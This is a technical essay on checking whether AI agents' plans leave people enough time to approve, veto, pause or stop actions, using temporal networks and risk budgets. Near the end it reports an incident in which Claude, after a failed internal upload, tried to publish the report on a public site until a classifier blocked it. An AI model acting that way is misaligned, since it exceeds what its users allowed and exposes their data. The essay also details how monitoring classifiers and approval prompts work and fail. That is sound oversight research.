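Many automated planners also build plans one action at a time. *Efficient Processing of Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty* (Nilsson, Kvarnström and Doherty, 2015) recommends checking the plan after every addition. An empty plan always passes. If an addition makes the plan fail, the planner should backtrack, because adding more steps or limits can't make the plan controllable again.

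If the larger plan had a safe strategy, the agent could use it for the smaller plan by pretending that the extra steps were there and had taken some fixed, permitted durations. This would satisfy every limit in the smaller plan, so the smaller plan would have passed too.

The argument doesn't apply if the agent gains information about the existing steps. An early estimate of the preparation time can make the booking plan workable, but an STNU can't represent such an estimate. Events during the run can also help. The maintenance plan with a slot that closes at minute 65 fails at the start, but if the preparation ends after 30 minutes, the rest of the plan passes. An agent that started in the hope of a short preparation would still have risked leaving the reviewer too little time.

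A plan still needs a check even if the agent replans after every event. *Proactive and Reactive Constraint Programming for Stochastic Project Scheduling with Maximal Time-Lags* (van den Houten, Planken and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways to schedule projects with uncertain durations. One fixed the start times in advance, one made a new schedule whenever an activity took more or less time than expected, and one ran an STNU with RTE*. The rescheduling method had to estimate the durations of unfinished activities, so an activity that took longer than estimated could leave it with no workable schedule. The STNU method gave the best schedules overall, with reasonable computing times.

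### Rechecking only what changed

An *incremental* algorithm starts from a network that has passed and works out the consequences of a new or tighter limit. FastIDC applies rules much like those of the full dynamic test to each changed edge, then to every edge that changes as a result, working back towards the start of the plan. The corrected version also keeps a second graph that records which events must come before others. It rejects any change that creates a loop in this graph, because some event would then have to happen before itself.

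FastIDC may tighten the same edge many times before the edge reaches its final value. EfficientIDC avoids much of this repetition by processing events instead of edges, with later events first. For each event, it uses a shortest-path search to find many derived limits at once. It may still have to restart its work on an event if it finds another event that must happen later. Efficient2IDC instead pauses its work on the first event, processes the later one and then resumes.

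| Algorithm | Worst case for one change |
|---|---|
| FastIDC, corrected and with a good processing order | O(n⁴) |
| EfficientIDC | O(n⁴), but O(n³) per change when averaged over building a whole plan |
| Efficient2IDC | O(n³) |

Morris's 2014 algorithm can check a whole plan in O(n³) steps, so incremental checking, even with Efficient2IDC, is no faster in the worst case. Incremental checking can save time when a change affects only a small part of a large network. A full check is simpler for a plan with a few approvals, and it also handles changes that loosen or remove a limit. After such a change, an incremental algorithm would still keep the stricter limits it derived earlier.

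### A rule for growing plans

An agent can use these results to protect review windows while its plan grows. It should recheck the plan before each commitment, meaning a step that it can't take back or that starts a duration it doesn't choose. Sending a request and submitting a payment are both commitments. The recheck has four parts:

1. Enter the times of all events so far. If a step is still running, raise its minimum duration to the time it has already taken.
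2. Add the new steps, along with any approval gates or veto windows they need.
3. Leave the existing review windows unchanged.
4. Run the check. If the new plan passes, convert it to dispatchable form and use it. If it fails, keep the old plan.

The last part is safe as far as timing goes. The old plan passed the check, and the executor has followed its dispatchable form, so the agent can still complete that plan within the limits. The second part is necessary because a payment with no veto window would easily pass the check.

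Suppose the agent wants to run an extra test, taking 5 to 12 minutes, between the preparation and the request. If it proposes this at the start, the revised plan fails the check, because the preparation, test and reply could take as long as 40 + 12 + 30 = 82 minutes. If it proposes the same test when the preparation has just ended at minute 25, the revised plan passes. The test ends by minute 37, so the agent can send the request by minute 40 as required, and the answer comes by minute 70. A plan with a test that could take 18 minutes would still fail, because the preparation results could be more than 15 minutes old when the agent sent the request.

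The rule can't guarantee time for steps nobody has planned yet. Suppose the agent sends its request at minute 40 and then discovers that a security reviewer must also approve the change once the first reviewer has answered. If the second review can also take 30 minutes, the two reviews may not fit in the slot. Every earlier check was correct, but none included the second review. The longer plan fails the rule, and the old plan no longer meets the company's requirements, so the agent must not commit the change.

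The agent therefore needs a safe way to stop at every stage, such as the rollback, and the plan has to leave enough time to use it even if the agent finds a problem late.

A designer who expects further reviews can reserve time for them with a placeholder, such as a second contingent link of 5 to 30 minutes after the first reply. With this placeholder, the maintenance plan fails the check before the agent starts, while the team can still ask for a longer slot. The placeholder helps only if the designer anticipates another review and allows enough time for it.

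## Where the duration bounds come from, and what to do without firm ones

Every check so far relies on the duration bounds being correct. The maintenance plan passes on the assumption that the preparation takes at most 40 minutes and the reviewer answers within 30. If she needs 36 minutes on a night when the preparation takes 40, the agent misses the slot, and the check doesn't measure how often that might happen.

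A designer can enforce some upper bounds. If the agent abandons any preparation that reaches 40 minutes, then 40 minutes is a true maximum, and a timeout can limit the wait for a reply in the same way. Many teams already limit their agents similarly. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2026) surveyed the developers of 86 agents in production or pilot use and found that 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. A step limit bounds the total time only if each step also has a time limit. Ten steps of at most four minutes each fit into 40 minutes, but without those time limits a single hanging command can use up all 40.

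Enforcing a cutoff also means losing the work in every run or review that reaches it. To choose a sensible cutoff, the designer has to know how often durations come near it.

### How long agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the length of turns in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median turn took about 45 seconds, and the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January.

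In early January, the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 60 times as long as the median turn, so bounds based on typical turns would have been far too low. A 25-minute bound set in September from the 99.9th percentile would have failed more often by January, and tracking the median would not have revealed the change. The 99.9th percentile also rose smoothly across model releases, so measuring again only when a new model came out could have missed the increase. Anthropic suggests that the rise may reflect growing user trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product.

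The true tail is probably longer than these figures, because people cut some turns short. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. The statistics count each interrupted turn at the length it had reached, and nobody knows how long it would have lasted. An agent working overnight would have kept going because nobody would have been there to interrupt it.

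Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) extends the data to April 2026, but counts actions instead of minutes. A prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. Novices' prompts led to about five actions and experts' to about twelve. A bound taken from one team's records may therefore not suit another team using the same agent.

Many developers have had little reason to look for firm bounds. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and 17% had no explicit limit. Most of the agents in their interviews do background work, where a slow answer is still faster than waiting for a person to do the job, so delays matter less than they would in a maintenance slot.

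### Asking the agent for an estimate

An agent could also predict how long its own steps will take. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) tested this with four language models on 68 tasks, from a trivial program to a very hard one. Each model estimated how many seconds it would take to do a task, then did it. Garikaparthi measured the time from the request to the complete response.

| Model | Median ratio of estimate to actual time | Correlation between the two |
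|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

The paper's headline figure, an overestimate of four to seven times, describes only the two OpenAI models. The two smaller open models usually guessed too low, which is the more dangerous mistake for an upper bound. Guessing too high can only make the check reject a plan that would have worked. OLMo3-7B overestimated easy tasks, but its estimates for very hard ones, where low guesses matter most, were only about 0.39 times the actual duration.

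Dividing every GPT-5 estimate by six wouldn't solve the problem, because a correlation of 0.55 leaves most of the variation unexplained. The models' time estimates seem to depend on how difficult a task looks. Garikaparthi also asked them which of two tasks would take longer, and included eleven pairs in which the task labeled harder finished sooner. GPT-5 chose correctly in two of them.

Results were similar for longer work with tools. In six tasks, such as building a web page or debugging a project with several files, the advance estimates were wrong by a factor of five to ten. When asked afterwards, GPT-4o estimated that tasks that had run for ten minutes had taken 30 seconds. These models are no longer the newest, but Garikaparthi gives a reason for the errors that doesn't depend on the model's skill: duration depends on hardware, network delays and tools, which the model can't observe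 while it writes its answer. The executor can observe them, has a clock, and can keep a log of earlier runs of the same step. That log is a better source for a bound than the model's estimate.

### How long people take

For the time people take, *Sensitivity Analysis for Dynamic Control of PSTNs with Skewed Distributions*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, cites an online game in which a person and a robot packed boxes together, and a study of reaction times. A *log-normal* distribution fit the durations best in both. The logarithm of a log-normal duration follows a bell curve, and the duration itself has a long tail on the slow side.

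Suppose a reviewer's response times are log-normal, with a median of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 0.7 for the natural logarithm of the time in minutes. One response in a hundred then takes more than 51 minutes, and one in a thousand takes more than 87. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put the one-in-a-thousand response at 44 minutes, so a designer who assumed one would set the bound at about half the right value.

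Judging a database change is very different from packing boxes, so a team should fit the curve to its own approval records, and it needs many of them. If a reviewer has answered 300 requests and never taken more than 35 minutes, the true share of slower answers could still be 1%. At that rate, 300 requests in a row would include no slow answers about one time in twenty.

### Probabilities instead of bounds

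Since no finite bound covers a long tail completely, some planners have dropped the bounds. A *probabilistic simple temporal network*, or PSTN, gives each contingent link a probability distribution for its duration. Tsamardinos, Pollack and Ramakrishnan proposed it in *Assessing the Probability of Legal Execution of Plans with Temporal Uncertainty* (2003) for plans that fail the dynamic test. The test on an STNU doesn't show whether a failing plan would work on 99 nights out of 100 or almost never.

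The *risk* of a strategy is the probability that it breaks at least one requirement constraint, and a *chance constraint* caps that risk, for example at 5%. Calculating the risk exactly is hard because it means adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of durations that break a requirement constraint.

Fang, Wang and Williams (2022), in *Chance-constrained Static Schedules for Temporally Probabilistic Plans*, avoid this by turning the PSTN back into an STNU:

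1. Divide the permitted risk among the contingent links, with separate shares for the short and the long end of each distribution.
2. Set each link's bounds so that the probability of a duration outside them equals that link's shares.
3. Run the ordinary check on the resulting STNU.
4. If it fails, divide the risk differently and try again.

If the STNU passes, a safe strategy keeps every limit as long as all the durations stay within their bounds. The probability that at least one duration falls outside its bounds is at most the sum of the shares, so the probability that the agent breaks a limit can't exceed the budget.

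How the planner divides the risk can decide whether a plan passes. In an example from Fang and colleagues, an underwater vehicle has to travel for at least 4 hours and then collect samples for at least 6½ hours before an eruption on the seabed. The eruption time follows a bell curve with a mean of 15 hours after the start of the day and a standard deviation of 2½ hours. The scientists accept a 5% risk. If they split it evenly between early and late eruptions, the bounds are roughly 10 and 20 hours, and the plan fails because the work takes at least 10½ hours. But a late eruption does no harm, so they can assign almost all of the risk to early ones. The plan then passes with bounds of 10½ hours and 23 hours 20 minutes, which still cover more than 95% of the probability.

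### A 5% budget for the maintenance plan

If the agent in the maintenance plan asks and commits as soon as it can, only slow steps do harm. The longest preparation and the longest reply together must take no more than 75 minutes, so the designer can spend the whole budget on the slow ends of the two distributions. (In the payment example, where people have to recall a payment before it settles, the risk would belong at the fast end.)

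Suppose the team's records show log-normal preparation times with a median of 28 minutes and a standard deviation of 0.15 for the logarithm. The reviewer's answers follow the curve described earlier, with a median of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 0.7. Three ways to divide the 5% give these bounds:

| Share for the preparation | Share for the reply | Longest preparation | Longest reply | Total | Result |
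|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 37.6 min | 39.4 min | 77.0 min | fails |
| 4% | 1% | 36.4 min | 51.0 min | 87.4 min | fails |
| 1% | 4% | 39.7 min | 34.1 min | 73.8 min | passes |

Compared with an even split of the risk, the split in the last row lengthens the preparation's bound by about two minutes and shortens the reply's by more than five. The reply time has the longer tail, so each percentage point of risk assigned to the reply shortens its bound by more than the same point would shorten the preparation's.

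In whole minutes, the designer can set bounds of 40 for the preparation and 35 for the reply. The preparation then exceeds its bound on 0.87% of nights and the reply on 3.68%, for a total of 4.55%. The plan's original bounds of 40 and 30 left five minutes of the slot unused and gave a total of 6.7%, which is over the budget.

The 4.55% is a ceiling on how often the agent misses the slot. If the two durations are independent and the agent keeps waiting until the slot closes, it misses on only about 1.5% of nights, because a slow reply usually follows an ordinary preparation. For a plan this small, a team could find that figure by simulating many nights. Tsamardinos and colleagues also describe a quick way to find an upper limit on the success rate, by looking for durations that no successful schedule could contain. Here, a reply that takes more than 75 minutes always misses the slot. This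 happens on 0.2% of nights, so no strategy can succeed on more than 99.8% of them. If a plan's upper limit is too low, the planner can reject the plan without further work.

The budget treats every broken limit alike, which is a weakness when some limits protect people. Suppose the agent uses a veto window of 35 minutes and the preparation takes 45. The agent can meet the deadline by giving people only 30 minutes, or keep the full window and miss the slot, and either counts as one failure. The designer should therefore program the executor to miss the deadline rather than shorten the window, so that the 5% allowance covers only missed slots.

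The reviewer's slow answers pose a similar problem. A 35-minute timeout cuts off 3.68% of her reviews, probably including those of the changes that were hardest to judge. If the agent then goes ahead without an answer, it skips the reviews that matter most while staying within the risk budget.

### Methods and how well they did

Fang and colleagues look for fixed timetables, so they use the strong test. One of their programs passes all the constraints to a general optimizer. A faster one has two parts, the first of which proposes a division of the risk and the second of which tests it. If the division fails the test, the second part returns the negative cycle, and the first rules out every division that would leave the same conflict.

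*Robust Execution of Probabilistic STNs* (Hunsberger and Posenato, 2024) applies the idea to the dynamic test. Its program starts with very wide bounds and uses findSRNC to find a failing cycle. An optimizer then tightens the bounds in that cycle until its total is no longer negative, while giving up as little probability as possible. The program repeats this until the network passes, then converts the network to dispatchable form and runs it with RTE*.

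They tested 79 random networks modelled on business processes, with 200 simulated runs each:

| Uncertain steps | All durations within bounds | Some outside, but the run succeeded | Some outside, and the run failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73% | 5% | 22% |
| 100 | 66% | 6–8% | 26–28% |
| 150 | 58% | 4–7% | 35–38% |
| 200 | 53% | 8% | 39% |

The ranges come from running the plan in two ways, acting either as early as possible or in the middle of each permitted interval. Neither was clearly better. The failure rates are high partly because these networks were uncontrollable to begin with and contained dozens of uncertain steps. Even if each of 200 independent steps stays within its bounds 99.5% of the time, all of them do so in only 37% of runs. A plan with two or three approvals is much more likely to stay within its bounds.

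An agent can also recalculate the risk while it works. *Robust Execution of Probabilistic Temporal Plans* (Lund, Dietrich and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that excludes the same share of probability from each uncertain step's possible durations, and searches for the smallest share that gives a workable timetable. In its example, two robots must arrive within two minutes of each other, after trips that take about six and two minutes. If both leave at once, they succeed 17% of the time. Making the faster robot wait a fixed time raises this to 25%. Recalculating both when a robot arrives and while one is still on its way raises it to 68%.

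Recalculation again did best on their random networks. The rule of acting as early as possible came second, ahead of the fixed timetables and a method based on dynamic controllability. Recalculation took less than half a second per decision, which is negligible compared with the time a human review takes.

The maintenance agent could do the same when the preparation ends. If the preparation took 25 minutes, the reviewer has 50 minutes left and misses the slot with a probability of about 1.1%. If it took 45 minutes, she has 30 minutes left and the probability is 5.8%. A team could tell the agent to ask for approval in the first case and to postpone the change in the second, so that nobody spends time on a review that may come too late.

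Modeling the exact shape of the distribution may matter less than one would expect. Chen and colleagues tested existing methods on 709 networks with several kinds of distribution, then adapted the methods to skewed ones. The adaptations made little difference. In one network they examined closely, planning with the correct skewed distribution worked about as well as planning with a bell curve. The actual shape of the durations, however, greatly affected how often plans succeeded. On one set of networks, a method succeeded in 77% of runs when the long tail was on the slow side but in only 8% when it was on the fast side.

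### Delays with a common cause

A busy reviewer is slow with every request she gets that day, and a complicated change takes longer both to prepare and to review, so such durations aren't independent. Lund and colleagues and Tsamardinos and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the separate steps, which is correct only if the durations are independent. Fang and colleagues add the risks instead, which gives a valid upper bound on the overall risk however the durations depend on each other.

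In the maintenance plan, the agent misses the slot on about 1.5% of nights if the durations are independent. If the slowest preparations always came with the slowest replies, it would miss the slot on 2.9% of nights, still below the ceiling of 4.55%.

Multiplying probabilities as if delays were independent causes the largest errors for backups. Suppose the company adds a second reviewer in case the first is late, and each is late on 5% of nights. If their delays are independent, both are late on 0.25% of nights. If they attend the same meetings, or the same message system fails for both, they could both be late on as many as 5% of nights, in which case adding the second reviewer would not help. The error is smaller when the plan needs answers from both reviewers. Both would be on time on about 90% of nights if their delays were independent, and on 95% if they were always late together.

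A budget of 5% is also an average over busy and quiet days. A reviewer who is late with half her answers on one day in ten, and never late on the others, meets it exactly. But on her busy days, a plan that depends on a prompt answer has at best an even chance of getting one. If the agent can see her calendar or the length of her queue, it should use a separate distribution of response times for busy days and rerun the check before starting the plan.

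A reviewer's response time can also depend on the time of day, but Tsamardinos and colleagues define the probabilities so that they depend only on how long ago a step began. A request sent at 12:50 would have the same chance of an answer within 30 minutes as one sent at 14:10, even if the reviewer goes to lunch at 13:00. The modeller has to add the reviewer's working hours as separate limits or keep separate records for requests that arrive just before a break.

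### When an answer may never come

Some requests get no answer at all. If this happens to 3% of them and the rest follow the same curve as before, no bound on the reply, however long, can cover more than 97% of nights. The bounds of 40 and 35 minutes would then carry a total risk of about 7.4%. To get back under 5%, the designer could allow 42 minutes for the preparation and 45 for the reply, but the slot would have to stay open until minute 87. If more than 5% of requests went unanswered, even an unlimited slot wouldn't bring the risk under 5%.

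The designer therefore has to state separately what is certain and what is only likely. If silence at an approval gate means "refuse", the agent may not commit without a yes, whatever the duration distributions are. The 5% budget limits only the chance that no answer arrives in time for the slot. If no answer comes overnight, anything the agent must then do, such as a rollback, has to work without one and needs its own time in the plan.

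A veto window doesn't protect against notices that go unseen. If 3% of notices never reach anyone, the agent goes ahead in those cases with nobody able to object. Making the window longer doesn't help, and the network will still show that the agent kept the minimum gap every time. The agent could wait for confirmation that someone has seen the notice before starting the window, so that an unseen notice blocks the action.

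If a team calculates response times only from answered requests, it leaves out the 3% that went unanswered, and the reviewer looks more reliable than she is. The log has to include every request, with timeouts marked as unanswered. If the team instead records a timeout as a 35-minute reply, the fitted curve will show that she always answers within 35 minutes, which is false.

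## How the check fits the approval steps of current AI agents

The maintenance agent asks one reviewer about one change. Agents in everyday use involve people in several other ways. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) covers 21 production systems as of April 2026. In 15 of them, users approve or reject individual operations while the agent works. In 16, users set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may open, and in 14 they write rules for it to follow.

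In February 2026, the default settings of Anthropic's Claude Code required users to approve each action. Users could also review a plan before the agent started, or interrupt the agent while it worked. In August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier checks each tool call (a command or request that the agent sends to other software) and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In April, Wang and colleagues had found no production system that relied on a language model to judge whether an action matched the user's intent, but Claude Code, one of the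 systems they discuss, now does so by default.

Other designs leave decisions about risky steps to people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends three tiers. The agent carries out safe, reversible actions, such as searches, without asking. It also carries out recoverable actions, such as editing a file, but notifies the user, who can undo them. It waits for approval before taking irreversible actions. In *Agent-First Tool API*, an agent that has to wait receives an estimate of how long the approval will take. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds escalation, which suspends the agent until a person or system with more authority responds.

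### From approving to interrupting

Claude Code users rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. According to Blockchain News's report on a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic cautions that manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the increase in automatic approval may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences.

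When a user interrupts an agent instead of approving each step, timing matters more because the agent no longer waits for the user. A late stop command may come after the harm has happened.

It also makes old timing records misleading. A user who approves every command is usually at the keyboard and may answer within seconds, but someone who leaves the agent running for hours may be asleep when it asks a question. An upper bound on reply time based on the first kind of session would be far too low for the second.

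According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Rejecting a plan may only mean that the user wanted different work, so the gap doesn't prove that people check plans more carefully for danger. But a plan gives the reviewer one decision at a fairly predictable time, instead of dozens scattered through the session.

### The constraint behind each arrangement

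Each of these arrangements has a counterpart in a timing network. The translation below applies the earlier definitions of gates, veto windows and stop commands to them, but it isn't a published method.

| Arrangement | Constraint | Times the system has to record |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before a tool call | a contingent link from the request to the delivered answer, and a commit after that answer | request shown, answer given, answer delivered, timeouts |
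| Plan preview | an approval gate before the first step, and a limit on the plan's age at later steps | plan shown, plan approved, start of each step |
| Notice with a chance to undo | a minimum time between the notice and the moment when undoing stops working | action, notice seen, undo completed, last moment for undoing |
| Escalation | a second contingent link that starts when the first reviewer passes the request on or runs out of time | handover, second answer |
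| Pause | a contingent link whose length the person decides, while outside deadlines keep running | start and end of the pause |
| Stop | a minimum time between the first visible sign of trouble and the irreversible effect | sign visible, order given, agent halted, last effect |

A plan preview can't replace a later gate if the evidence the reviewer needs at that gate doesn't exist yet. In the maintenance plan, the reviewer could approve the sequence of steps at minute 0, but she wouldn't know whether the steps had worked until the test results arrived between minutes 20 and 40.

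Undoing an action has a deadline too. Suppose an agent moves old files to a recycle bin that empties after 60 minutes. The notice takes up to 4 minutes to arrive, the owner opens it within 30 minutes, and reviewing and restoring the files takes another 11. That adds up to at most 45 minutes, so the owner has time to restore the files. But if the owner reads notices only in the morning, a move made at night becomes irreversible before the owner learns of it, even though the designer classed it as recoverable.

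Escalation often starts too late. If the maintenance agent waits the full 30 minutes for the first reviewer after a 40-minute preparation, only 5 minutes of the slot remain for anyone else to respond. The designer could notify both reviewers at the start and accept the first answer, provided each has the authority to decide.

Pauses also take time. Herrmann describes a driver who halts an automatic parking system until a group of preschoolers has passed, then lets it continue. When someone pauses the maintenance agent, the slot's closing time doesn't move. On the slowest night, the agent has five minutes to spare, so a longer pause can make it miss the slot. If the designer reserves no time for pauses, people may hesitate to pause the agent.

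Some systems already keep much of the timing data. The design by Bindschaedler and colleagues stores timestamps with each approval, along with the evidence the reviewer saw. But an approval's timestamp doesn't show when the reviewer opened the request. A reviewer who answers after 28 minutes may have read for all 28, or spent 27 in a meeting and read for one. The system should also record when the request appeared on the reviewer's screen, although even that doesn't prove the reviewer was looking at it.

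### How long a stop takes

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is one of the few published figures for stop latency, the time between ordering a stop and the system halting.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* notes that agents can make hundreds of tool calls per minute. At 240 calls per minute, an agent could make 140 more calls in the 35 seconds after someone ordered it to stop. Stopping the model's output also doesn't recall commands the agent has already sent.

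The 35-second stop latency begins only when a person orders the stop. Suppose the maintenance agent's commit copies a table, which takes 3 to 8 minutes, and then deletes the original. An error becomes visible as soon as the copying starts. If the person on duty needs up to 4 minutes to notice it and order a stop, and the stop takes another 35 seconds, the deletion must come at least 4 minutes and 35 seconds after the copying starts. A program that deletes the original as soon as the copy is complete might do so after 3 minutes, which is 1 minute and 35 seconds too early. Halving the stop latency would save only 17.5 seconds. Making the agent wait before deleting would solve the problem, as long as the slot had room for the wait.

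### What laws and guidelines require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. People must be able to interrupt such a system with a stop button or similar procedure, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. The article sets no minimum time for these interventions, but a system would be hard to reconcile with it if people had no time to override a decision before it took effect or to reverse it while they still could.

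Whether Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies depends on what the agent does. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act has no legal category for agents. The paper classifies an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, while an ordinary programming agent is mainly subject to transparency rules. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 was to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed postponing that date in its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, so providers need to check the current text for the date in force. The paper also found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

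The 2026 Singapore Consensus goes into more detail about stopping agents. It says operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must not be able to tamper with these controls. Developers should offer graduated responses, from slowing the agent down to shutting it off. The guidance on interruptibility gives no times either, and "at any point" can't be met literally for irreversible actions. A designer can come close by leaving a window for intervention before every irreversible step, and the check can establish whether all the windows fit into the plan.

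Ghanem's comparison of the time available with the time a competent reviewer needs is easier to quantify. Ghanem suggests tracking the median review time, the length of the queue and the time to halt in practice drills. The median is a weak basis for a guarantee, because half of all reviews take longer. Recorded times also measure how long reviewers take, not how long they need, so the median would be low if everyone approved within ten seconds, even if a competent review needed longer.

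Ghanem also recommends inserting known faults and counting how many the reviewers catch. A team could use the same faults to measure how long a proper review takes, by comparing catch rates in short and long reviews. This would be a much better basis for setting the minimum window than ordinary response times.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* reduces delays by holding only the actions that depend on a pending decision. A timing network can help identify these actions, because any step that its constraints force to come after the reply, directly or through other steps, has to wait. Suppose the maintenance agent also has to delete old backups before minute 75, and the deletion takes 20 minutes. If the agent held everything until a reply at minute 70, it would finish deleting them at minute 90, after the deadline. If it deletes them while the reviewer reads, it can finish by minute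 60, so the deletion gives nobody a reason to shorten the review.

The check works only if the modeller has listed the dependencies. For example, if the reviewer wants to compare the new tables with an old backup, deleting the backups during her review would destroy her evidence. The modeller therefore has to add a constraint that the deletion happens only after she replies.

### Order rules and timing checks

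Many safety tools for agents enforce the order of actions while the agent runs. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present one called Agent-C. A developer writes rules such as "before the agent opens an order, it must have confirmed the customer's identity". Agent-C then works in four steps:

1. It keeps a numbered list of the agent's tool calls, with their inputs and results.
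2. When the language model proposes a new call, Agent-C adds it to the list provisionally.
3. A logic solver tests whether the longer list still satisfies every rule.
4. If it does, the call goes ahead. If not, Agent-C makes the model generate a different call, and after too many failed attempts it records an error instead.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 77.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 83.7%. With it, both models followed the rules in every case and completed slightly more tasks. The perfect score follows from the design, since Agent-C refuses any call that breaks a rule, but the result depends on the developer having written the right rules.

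"Temporal" here refers to position in the list. The seventh call comes after the sixth, whether one second or one week passes between them. For the maintenance plan, a developer could require an earlier approval of the same change before any commit. Agent-C would then catch some mistakes that the controllability check can't, and the reverse is also true:

| What happens | Order rule while the agent runs | Controllability check beforehand |
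|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to commit without an approval | refuses the commit | can't detect it, because the check covers the plan and not the agent's behaviour |
| The approval was for a different change | refuses the commit, if the rule compares the two | can't detect it, because the network contains only times |
| The agent plans to ask at minute 50 | allows the request | requires it by minute 45 |
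| The slot is too short for the slowest preparation and review | allows the agent to start | fails the plan |
| A veto notice goes out one second before the change | allows the change | fails the plan if it requires a 35-minute window |

Agent-C can look up outside facts through functions that developers supply, so a developer could narrow the gap by adding a function that returns the number of minutes since a notice went out. A rule requiring at least 35 minutes would then enforce the veto window, but it would not show beforehand that the window and the deadline were incompatible.

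Refusing calls also can't make an agent act on time. Agent-C's "after" rule can require an agent that opens a file to close it later, for example, but the rule sets no deadline. To get the request out by minute 45, the system needs an executor that sends it or at least raises an alarm when the time is near. The two tools therefore work best together, with the check supplying the deadlines and minimum gaps, the executor acting on them, and the order rules blocking commits that nobody approved.

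### How little published work exists

No one seems to have published a strong, weak or dynamic controllability test of a language-model agent's approval steps. The most closely related work uses other methods.

Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, represent an agent's workflow as a Petri net, a diagram in which actions use up and produce marks. Each approval is a mark that one deployment uses up, so the agent can't reuse it. As in an STNU, some events are outside the designer's control, including tool results and people's decisions. They use the net to calculate a supervisor that prevents unsafe states however those events turn out. The net doesn't include durations, so the supervisor can guarantee that approval comes before deployment, but not that the reviewer had half an hour to decide.

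In Gu and Zhu's example, an agent releases software while an incident may freeze all releases at any moment. They found that safe deployment needs a step that the supervisor can still refuse after the rollout has started, because otherwise the release could go live after the freeze. Splitting the rollout into two phases provides such a step. If people are to use the gap between the phases, a timing network can establish how long the gap has to be and whether it fits before the deadline.

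*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey from August 2026, helps to explain why durations are so often missing. It reports that temporal logic has become the dominant language for specifying what agents may do, and that the two standard forms of this logic assume discrete steps rather than continuous time. The checker in *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), for example, compares a plan written by a language model with a set of temporal rules. It generally returns "Unknown" for rules with time bounds, because the plan's graph doesn't determine how much time has passed. Contingent links would supply the missing bounds on elapsed time for rules that can be written as difference constraints.

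The theorems about STNUs hold for any plan that matches the definitions, so they need no new proof for AI agents. Researchers haven't measured how well agents' plans match those definitions. It would be useful to know how many real approval plans fail the check, how often durations fall outside their bounds, and whether reviewers catch more mistakes when a plan guarantees them enough time.

### Plans without times, and actions outside the plan

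Many approval steps can be checked without a detailed plan from the agent. Agents rarely write out their plans with durations, and often choose the next step only after seeing the last result, but a team can write the outer workflow itself: prepare the change, ask for approval, wait for the reply, commit. Everything the agent does while preparing becomes one contingent link with a cutoff at 40 minutes, so the team has to estimate only one duration for that work, however many commands the agent runs.

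This simplification uses a single, wide range for the whole preparation, so the check may reject plans that a more detailed model would accept. The simplification also works only if the agent does nothing irreversible during the preparation. If the agent sends emails or deletes files at that stage, those actions need their own windows.

Actions that nobody listed are a more serious problem. In an incident Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. A network for the original task would have contained the upload and perhaps a review before it. That network would have passed the check, but the check would not have covered publishing to the public site. In this case, the auto mode classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision.

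The remedy is to refuse any irreversible action that isn't in the checked plan. The agent can still propose the action under the earlier rule for growing plans. Refusal works only for actions that someone can recognize as irreversible. Publishing a report is easy to recognize, but steps that are harmless individually and harmful together may not be.

### An open window and an inattentive reviewer

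A plan can guarantee a reviewer 30 minutes, but she may not use them well. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's own test of auto mode. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a programming study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

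The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic had a stake in the result. Even so, more time to respond would probably not have prevented most of these failures, because an ordinary permission prompt stays open until the user answers and a clearly dangerous command takes only seconds to recognize.

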